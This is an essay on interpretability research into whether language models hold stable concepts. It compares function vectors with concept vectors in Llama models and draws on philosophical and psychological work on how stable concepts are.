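Function Vectors from different formats could still have something in common despite their low similarity. Suppose 90 percent of each vector's squared length is a part that all concepts in a format share, as the cosine of 0.90 suggests. Even if the other 10 percent were identical for "antonym" in both formats, the two antonym vectors would have a cosine of only 0.10, assuming that the format parts are perpendicular. Cosine similarity could therefore easily miss a small shared linear representation of the concept, although Opiełka and colleagues argue that it should reveal any that exists. As with pictures, a fairer test would first subtract each format's average over the seven concepts.

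Their patching results suggest that the formats do share something. When they inserted head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23, compared with 0.41 for outputs from French prompts. The largest effect of patching from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts was only 0.02.

The same heads could have ranked highest on both measures, so the small overlap between the two lists is a real finding. In all four models, the top five heads for causal effect and the top five for concept score had none in common, although both kinds occurred in similar layers. The lists did overlap further down. Among the top 100 heads on each list, 28 appeared on both in Llama 3.1 8B and 6 in Llama 3.1 70B. Chance would give about 10 and 2, so a head with a high concept score is more likely than average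 to have a large causal effect.

### The opposite of "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues tested the vectors' effects using prompts with two competing patterns. Each prompt mixed three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, with two examples of English-to-French translation, and ended with a new English word. The models tended to translate it. The researchers then added a Function Vector or Concept Vector for the non-translation relation to the hidden state at the last token and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities.

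For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gave 49 percent to "sa", the start of the French *salé*, and 2 percent to "sweet". The table shows the largest changes, in percentage points, after adding antonym vectors from each format:

| Format that supplied the vector | Function Vector | Concept Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
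| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, two French words for "sweet". The Function Vector from French prompts therefore carried the idea of an opposite, but it also pushed the model towards French. The bracket is the start of a multiple-choice answer such as "(a)". Since the "salty" prompt offered no lettered options, we can't tell from the bracket whether that vector also carried the antonym relation. All three Concept Vectors raised "sweet" more than any other token, to between 37 and 56 percent.

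Similar differences appeared for other concepts and models. Function Vectors usually had the larger effect when they came from the same format as the test, but often lost much of that effect when they came from a different one. Concept Vectors had smaller effects that varied less. The full next-token distributions after steering with vectors from different formats were also more alike for Concept Vectors.

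The push towards French seems to come from a general signal for answering in a foreign language. In the larger models, Function Vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did.

Llama had a representation of "antonym" that largely survived a change of format, in a handful of heads in the same layers as the Function Vector heads. A researcher who had looked only at Function Vectors might have concluded that no such representation existed. An unstable readout therefore does not rule out a stable component elsewhere in the model.

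### How far the selection explains the result

Opiełka and colleagues chose the Concept Vector heads because their outputs grouped by concept across formats, so the selection guaranteed some of their later finding that Concept Vectors group this way. A stricter test would choose the heads using two formats and measure their invariance on a third.

The steering results are better evidence because the heads were not selected for their effect on answers, but the vectors still came from the same three formats. The researchers also chose the number of heads and the steering strength that gave the best average effect on antonym prompts across all formats, so the "salty" example comes from the concept they used to tune the method. This tuning may partly explain why steering with multiple-choice vectors worked better than it did in 2025.

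One test in a new setting used prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English, so the opposite of *vivo* ("alive") should be *muerto*. Concept Vectors from English prompts pushed Llama 3.1 70B towards the Spanish antonym rather than the English one. The effects were smaller than in the original test, but they suggest that the vector strengthens the antonym relation while the prompt determines the language.

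The small effects also limit the use of Concept Vectors, which did little when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. In the 2025 study, steering the 70-billion-parameter model without examples produced the right antonym 58 percent of the time with Function Vectors and 2 percent with Concept Vectors. Opiełka and colleagues reply that they don't offer Concept Vectors as a replacement. They say that Function Vectors can start a task, while Concept Vectors can only strengthen one already present in the prompt. They regard consistency, not the size of the effect, as the main finding.

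They describe the difference as one of abstraction, meaning that a relation is encoded without its surface details. A Function Vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", and a Concept Vector something closer to plain "antonym". This fits the results, but all seven concepts are relations between words, and it is an open question whether a model has similar heads for an object such as a dock. The heads were also selected for encoding all seven relations at once, so heads that specialise in one could have been missed.

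### Whether the model uses these heads

On their conference poster, Opiełka and colleagues put their main conclusion as a question: "LLMs Develop Abstract Representations of Concepts But Don't Rely on Them?" They suggest that the Concept Vector heads might detect the relation and pass it to the Function Vector heads, which carry it out, or that they might be a backup that has little effect while the main mechanism works.

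Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this in a follow-up experiment, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, by removing heads from 17 models. The models did a pattern task in which, for example, AAABAAA should continue with B. The researchers ranked the heads by the same two criteria and set their outputs to zero, starting from the top of each list. Removing Function Vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of heads at random. For Concept Vector heads, the largest difference was 20.7 points.

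So the models probably rely on Concept Vector heads to some extent. But the 20.7-point loss occurred after removing 19.5 percent of all heads, or about 1,000 in Llama 3.1 70B. The concept vectors in the "salty" example used only five heads, and the two lists of heads overlap more as they get longer. The random controls could also come from any layer, and Pinier and colleagues note that controls from matching layers would help separate the effect of the heads from that of their position.

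In the same study, removing 130 heads that attend to repeated symbols lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 5.5 points. But a classifier could still identify the pattern with 100 percent accuracy from the outputs of later Concept Vector heads.

### Smaller and larger changes of format

Switching from an open-ended question to multiple choice changes a prompt more than rewording it does, and vectors seem to transfer much better between rewordings. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used eight English templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". Nadaf calls the resulting vectors function vectors, but they are ordinary contrastive steering vectors computed from whole hidden states. In Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors produced the right answer 73.8 percent of the time on their own template and 74.4 percent on the others. The cosine similarity between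 two templates' vectors barely predicted transfer, explaining at most an additional 1.1 percent of the variance after accounting for the task. This is another reason not to read too much into the low cosines between formats.

Some vectors also transfer between text and images. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, took a hidden state from a prompt with text examples, such as Greece : Athens, and inserted it while the model processed a picture. The vision-language model Idefics2 then answered correctly 51 percent of the time, averaged over six tasks, compared with 1 percent without any indication of the task. Using its hidden states from image examples instead gave 31 percent. These results are consistent with those for Function Vectors, because a whole hidden state includes the outputs of both kinds of head, and both the text examples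 and the picture questions called for a short open-ended answer.

Stability alone doesn't show what a vector represents. *The Imposters Among Us*, a forum post about Llama 3.2 3B, describes Function Vectors meant to move a set number of months forward, such as from February to May. When the examples used only September to December, vectors from separate halves of the prompts had cosine similarities above 0.99, and steering with them raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26. But about 95 percent of the steered answers were a month next to the one in the question, whatever the intended number. Average accuracy didn't reveal this pattern because a neighbouring month is sometimes correct. The list of words that gained probability after "salty" is therefore useful additional evidence of what the Concept Vectors represent. It contained "sweet", "fresh" and "bland", all plausible opposites.

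### Pictures from attention heads

Nobody appears to have made images from Concept Vectors. The V-Lens draws whole hidden states, not the outputs of selected heads.

The closest work is *Decoding Vision Transformers* by Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), which studies CLIP's image encoder. They ran the encoder on random noise but pushed one head's output strongly towards its value for a real photograph. They held later components at their values for noise so that these could not add anything, then passed the result to an image generator. To check the pictures, they placed an object such as a flower over other photographs. Removing the heads whose pictures showed the flower moved the encoder's output back towards that of the original photograph more effectively than removing random heads did. The method therefore reveals something about individual heads, but its input is a photograph,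 so there is no query to reword.

Other studies have used head outputs in models that work with images, but not to picture a concept. Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, inserted averaged head outputs into an image-producing model and got it to perform tasks such as colouring a grey photograph. The image it produced was the result of the task, in this case the coloured photograph. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, built Function Vectors for relations such as "above" and "carrying" in models that took in images and answered in words.

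Relations are also hard to draw, because "antonym" has no appearance of its own. One possible solution is to look at how a vector changes a picture of something else, as Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) did in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*. They extracted contrastive vectors from text and added them while unified models generated images. A vector for formal language, for instance, led to more formal clothing and rooms. Of their eight main concepts, only left versus right, which is a relation, failed in most settings.

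An object would be easier to start with. In a unified model, a researcher could look for heads whose outputs group by object across descriptions, questions and languages, holding out one format for testing. The researcher could then use the V-Lens to draw the sum of those outputs. The lens would need recalibrating, because its averages and scales come from whole hidden states.

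## What it takes to say that a model has a concept

Llama 3.1 70B has attention heads whose outputs group antonym prompts together in three formats, but other heads contribute most to producing an antonym. Whether Llama has the concept of an antonym depends on what "having a concept" means. People use the phrase for at least four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Whether a changed picture counts against it |
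|---|---|---|
| Sorting: the model can tell docks from other things | Correct answers about new and unusual examples, in several formats | Hardly at all |
| Decoding: its hidden states contain information about docks | A probe that works on new examples and fails when the labels are shuffled | No, if both pictures show docks; very little if one is static |
| Stability: one component carries that information under every query | A component chosen with some queries that still works with others | Yes, if the picture comes from that component and varies more than new random starts explain |
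| Use: the model relies on that component | Altering the component changes answers about docks and little else | Not directly, because a picture doesn't show what later layers do |

The claims go further and further into the workings of the model, but they aren't strictly ordered from weaker to stronger. A model that sorts docks correctly must have information about docks in its last hidden states, because its answers come from them. The reverse doesn't hold, since Llama's Concept Vectors could indicate the right relation even when Llama answered wrongly. A model could also use its information about docks through one component for multiple-choice questions and another for drawing, without having any component that serves for both.

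Pictures mainly help us judge whether a model's concept stays stable across prompts. Unified models often named the right object while drawing the wrong one, so a bad picture is poor evidence that a model can't sort examples of a concept from non-examples.

### Information that the model uses

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns ideas from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests for language models. On this account, a set of hidden states represents a property if the states carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform a task, and a state could in principle misrepresent the property.

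A probe can test for information. If Z is the property and h the hidden state, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once the hidden state is known. A probe's expected loss on new examples can't be lower than H(Z | h), so it sets a minimum for the information. Suppose half of the inputs concern docks, which makes H(Z) 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the hidden states carry at least 0.8 bits. A probe with a loss of 1 bit shows nothing, because a better probe might exist. Recognisable and unrecognisable pictures differ in the same way.

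Harding adds that a single hidden state carries no information by itself, because information depends on how the states vary with the input. Likewise, an image of a dock is evidence about docks only if a query about obelisks would have produced a different image. If a generator drew a dock for every query, its pictures would be perfectly stable but carry no information.

Testing whether a model uses information requires an intervention. Suppose BERT is filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it relies on information about which nouns are singular, erasing that information should make the two verbs about equally likely. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the information, so Harding requires the erasure to increase the uncertainty of every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers.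 The erasure must also leave everything else in the hidden state unchanged, including the sentence's grammatical structure, because changes there could also affect BERT's answer.

The possibility of error matters because we want to explain failures as well as successes. In one of Harding's examples, BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation assumes that BERT represents nouns and verbs and misclassified this word. By the same reasoning, a model that responds to a query about docks with a picture of a crane may have both concepts and have mixed them up.

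These tests make a good case that causal use is what matters. Hidden states contain much incidental information, and if no later layer uses it, it explains neither the model's successes nor its mistakes. But information is always used for some task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the criteria makes claims about representation less general, and so less explanatory. For example, a vector that produces antonyms only in multiple-choice questions would meet the criteria for that task. Opiełka and colleagues found a split between heads that drive answers and heads that stay stable across formats, which gives the objection some force in practice.

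*Representation in large language models* also drops the requirement about error, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success in a particular task. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

### Stability as a requirement

Other philosophers put more weight on agreement between queries. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four standards for calling a representation inside a model a belief, each of which can be met to varying degrees.

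- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings are consistent with one another, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning doesn't change its reading. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should come out the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity: one method of reading works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
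- Use: the model relies on the representation in deciding what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein's best argument for coherence is that without it, there is no good answer to the question of what the model believes. If "Seven is larger than two" and a rewording of it gave very different readings, we would have no reason to prefer either. Coherence also matters in practice, because a measurement that changes with superficial phrasing can't support conclusions about new cases. In earlier work, they tested probes that were more than 80 percent accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

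These standards need some adjustment before they apply to concepts. Unlike a belief, "dock" can't be true or false, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that coherence and uniformity generally have no counterpart for linguistic properties such as grammatical number. For concepts, coherence could reasonably mean that queries with the same meaning lead to the same representation, and uniformity that the same method works for both docks and obelisks. MIMIC is not uniform in this sense because it uses different photographs for each concept. The V-Lens comes closer because it uses the same averages and scales for every concept.

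The standard is less demanding than it sounds, because it allows the two pictures of "dock" after "harbour" and after "laptop" to differ, as the meaning changed. Herrmann and Levinstein also describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that depends on the available methods. If a model tracked truth piecemeal, they would accept that it had beliefs in a sense, but no single representation of them, and a better method might later find a pattern. They leave open whether a belief must also persist over time. That question matters more since Lampinen and colleagues found factuality readings that reversed during a conversation.

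### How steady people's concepts are

It would be odd to require a model's concepts to be more stable than people's. Much of the evidence about people comes from typicality ratings, in which they judge how good an example of a category something is. Most people rate a dog as a more typical animal than a platypus. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found high agreement on such ratings, which suggested that people retrieve much the same stored concept each time.

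In 1987, Lawrence Barsalou challenged the view that people have stable concepts in long-term memory. Scott (2003) describes his challenge in detail before rejecting it in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*. Barsalou reported that two people's ratings of how typical items were of a category correlated at only 0.30 to 0.60 on average. When the same person rated the same items again, up to a month later, the correlation was mostly about 0.80. Context also changed the ratings. In another study, people rated coffee and tea as much more typical beverages than usual after reading about secretaries gossiping over a drink in mid-morning. American students judged robins and sparrows to be typical birds from an American point of view, and swans and peacocks to be typical from a Chinese one. Barsalou concluded that people construct concepts as they need them from part of what they know, and he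 called stable concepts an "analytic fiction".

Rosch's high agreement and Barsalou's low agreement are compatible, because Rosch had compared the averages of groups. If two people's ratings correlate at r, a standard formula predicts the correlation between the averages of two groups of n people:

r_group = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

In a group of 32 students, Scott found an average correlation of 0.46 between pairs of people and 0.84 between random halves of the group. With r = 0.46 and n = 16, the formula predicts 0.93 for the halves, a little higher than Scott found. Both correlations are valid, but only the one between pairs concerns individual minds.

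Scott replies to each of Barsalou's points. Most of the disagreement between a person's two sets of ratings concerned items of middling typicality, where it is easy to choose a different number on a seven-point scale. People were also more consistent when they ranked the items than when they rated them. As for context, someone who reads about the secretaries may be rating drinks against a different concept, such as "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning", in which case the concept of a beverage has stayed the same.

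The reply about context is plausible, but it can make the claim that concepts are stable impossible to disprove. If every change of context creates a new concept, no change in ratings could show that an old one had shifted. One could make the same reply about pictures, by saying that the query with the word "scene" was about dock scenes, not docks. That reply needs independent support, such as evidence that "scene" adds the same sky and water to pictures of other concepts.

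Participants in the usual studies see all the items in a category on one page, so the list itself might suggest what the category means. To test this, Scott showed 31 students one item at a time on a screen, in random order and mixed with items from nine other categories. Their average ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of the 32 students who had used printed lists, and at 0.81 to 0.97 with the ratings Rosch had collected almost 30 years earlier.

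The result shows that the list on the page does not create the typicality effect. It is weaker evidence against Barsalou, because it again relies on correlations between group averages. Nobody in the experiment rated the same items twice, and the average correlations between individuals, from 0.22 to 0.70, were mostly within the range Barsalou had reported.

### Concepts built for the occasion

Daniel Casasanto and Gary Lupyan went further than Barsalou in 2015, claiming that all concepts are ad hoc and that people construct them whenever they use them. *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity* (Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek, 2026) argues that this idea offers a new way to interpret research on how language influences thought. The idea is appealing because nobody observes a concept outside a context. Every rating, drawing or definition comes from some task, and researchers can only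 infer a context-free concept from these.

Defenders of stability reply that something must guide the construction. Hernández-Conde (2017), in *Life Cycle of a Concept in the Ad Hoc Cognition Framework*, distinguishes a stored stage in a concept's life, which can be stable, from an active stage, which depends on the context. Mazzone and Lalumera (2010), in *Concepts: Stored or Created?*, deny that we really have to choose between the two views. They argue that contextualists have not shown that concepts lack a stable core, but have helped to explain how such a core can produce different representations on demand.

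Storage and use are unusually easy to tell apart in a language model, because its weights stay fixed from one prompt to the next while it computes every hidden state afresh. The hidden state for "dock" is therefore trivially ad hoc, and it is equally trivial that something stored produces it. The interesting question is whether the weights produce these states in a regular way, so that someone who knows the hidden states for docks under two queries can predict the one under a third. Regular variation would fit Mazzone and Lalumera's view, even if no two hidden states were alike.

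Other philosophers doubt that a concept has to be a single thing. *The Theoretical Indispensability of Concepts*, a reply to the philosopher Edouard Machery, treats concepts as whatever representations underlie a range of abilities such as reasoning, planning and using language. These representations count as concepts because of the role they play, so they need not have the same form. *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids* similarly argues that a person has several concepts for the same category, and that context largely determines which information the person uses. Someone might recognize a dock by sight, know how to moor a boat at one and know what docks are for, without relying on a single body of knowledge for all three.

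On this view, three queries should be expected to produce three different pictures, and it is a mistake to search for a single dock vector. The view is weakest at explaining what makes the abilities one concept. If they had only the word "dock" in common, grouping them together would reflect English usage more than anything about the model. A researcher could test whether learning transfers between the abilities by training a model, using only multiple-choice questions, to answer that all docks in an invented country are painted red, and then asking it to draw a dock in that country. If the model drew a red dock, the abilities would be connected even if no single vector carried them all.

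### People and GPT-3 on the same tasks

Psychologists have compared how stable concepts are in people and in language models. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) used three methods to estimate how much similarity people see among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians.

The first estimate came from a Belgian study in Dutch, in which students had listed features of each thing and four raters had checked which features applied to which things. For the second, 18 Americans each saw 200 sets of three words and chose which of two was closer in meaning to the third. For the third, 10 Americans rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7. Suresh and colleagues turned each set of answers into a three-dimensional map of the 30 things. They then calculated how much of the variation in distances on one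 map was explained by the distances on another.

They gave GPT-3 the same tasks. For the feature task, they asked it to list the features of each of the 30 things, which produced 580 features in total, and then asked it whether each thing had each feature.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing features, comparing three words | 96% | 72% |
| Listing features, rating pairs | 84% | under 50% |
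| Comparing three words, rating pairs | 72% | under 50% |

Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a conceptual core that is fairly independent of the task, but that a language model may lack one. The model computes its representation of each word from the surrounding text, so it might organise the same concepts differently for each task.

The figures also fit a less sweeping conclusion. GPT-3 apparently had much of the human structure, but asking it to rate pairs from 1 to 7 was a poor way to measure that structure. Of the three tasks, the two that didn't involve rating pairs agreed with each other as well as the two human tasks that agreed least. The map built from GPT-3's features accounted for 89 percent of the variation in people's ratings of pairs, slightly more than people's own feature lists did, while GPT-3's own ratings accounted for only 51 percent.

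Barsalou's complaint about averages also applies to this study, because each human map combines the answers of many people. Different people did each task, so the study doesn't show how well one person's answers agree across the three tasks. GPT-3 is more like a single participant. The choice of items may also have raised the human scores. People's maps separated tools from reptiles sharply and showed much less structure within each group, so two maps could agree closely just because both had that division.

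Asking the models to reason step by step improved the agreement between maps for only some models. GPT-3 and the two FLAN models from Google that Suresh and colleagues also tested are now several generations old, so the numbers are of historical interest. The design is still useful, and would be especially useful if the same people did all three tasks and a current model repeated each task several times.

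### From a changed picture to a missing concept

The argument that a changed picture shows the absence of a concept has more steps than it seems to.

1. Two queries with the same meaning produced different pictures of a dock.
2. If the pictures differ, the model represents docks differently under the two queries.
3. If it represents docks differently under the two queries, it has no single representation of docks.
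4. A model with no single representation of docks does not have the concept.
5. Therefore, the model does not have the concept of a dock.

Step 2 fails first, because the random start and the template's other words can change the picture while the representation of the dock stays the same. People vary similarly when they have to supply the details themselves. In studies that Scott describes, people listed the properties of the same nouns twice, a week apart, and their two lists overlapped by about 0.50, where 1 means identical. An inverted picture is more like such a list than a rating, because neither the target nor the query specifies most of what the picture contains.

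An experiment that crosses concepts, queries and seeds would largely repair this step if it found a large interaction between concept and query.

Some invented probabilities show how much the controls could help. Suppose a single pair of pictures will differ 60 percent of the time if the model has a stable representation and 90 percent of the time if it doesn't. Someone who began with even odds and saw a pair differ should be only 60 percent sure that there is no stable representation, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the controls cut false alarms from 60 to 10 percent and still caught 80 percent of the cases with no stable representation, the same calculation would give 89 percent.

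Even then, step 3 would need repair. Whole hidden states can differ while part of them stays the same, as the Concept Vectors did when the Function Vectors changed with the format. To repair the step, a researcher would have to search for a shared component and not find one, using a method that does find such components for other concepts in the same model. Otherwise, a shared component might exist that the method missed.

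Anyone who thinks of concepts as clusters of abilities, or as built for each occasion, will reject Step 4. Persuading them would take behavioural evidence that the model confuses docks with other things in several formats, or fails to apply under one query what it learned under another. But a model that failed in those ways would probably seem to lack the concept even if its pictures never changed.

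### From a stable picture to a concept

The opposite argument is shorter.

1. Several queries produced similar pictures of a dock.
2. The pictures would not be similar unless the model had one representation of docks that all the queries reached.
3. A model with such a representation has the concept of a dock.
4. Therefore, the model has the concept of a dock.

Step 2 fails because the pictures can be similar because of something other than a shared representation, such as MIMIC's photographs of docks or the word "dock" written across each image. If a strong prior makes the pictures similar 95 percent of the time with a stable representation and 90 percent of the time without one, seeing similar pictures raises the probability of a stable representation only from 50 to 51 percent. With the controlled method from the earlier example, those figures would be 90 and 20 percent, and the probability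 would rise from 50 to 82 percent.

To fix this step, a researcher would need queries that don't name the dock, a prior that contains no docks, and pictures of other concepts for comparison.

The choice of those other concepts matters. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe for truth may detect a property that merely coincides with truth in the test questions, such as being easy to verify online. Similarly, a picture of a wooden platform surrounded by rippled water fits "dock", but it also fits "pier" or "waterfront", and a model that represented only waterfronts could draw it every time. Testing with piers could reveal this problem, as could testing with a loading dock behind a warehouse, where there is no water, but obelisks and compasses can't.

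Step 3 doesn't test whether the model uses the representation. For those who care about abilities or causal roles, a stable representation is not enough if it never affects what the model does. To test for use, the researcher would apply Harding's intervention, erasing the component behind the pictures and checking whether the model became worse at telling docks from piers, in words as well as images, and under queries not used to find the component. Erasing random components of the same size should do much less damage. The model should also remain as good as before at questions about boats and water, because otherwise the erasure may have removed much more than information about docks.
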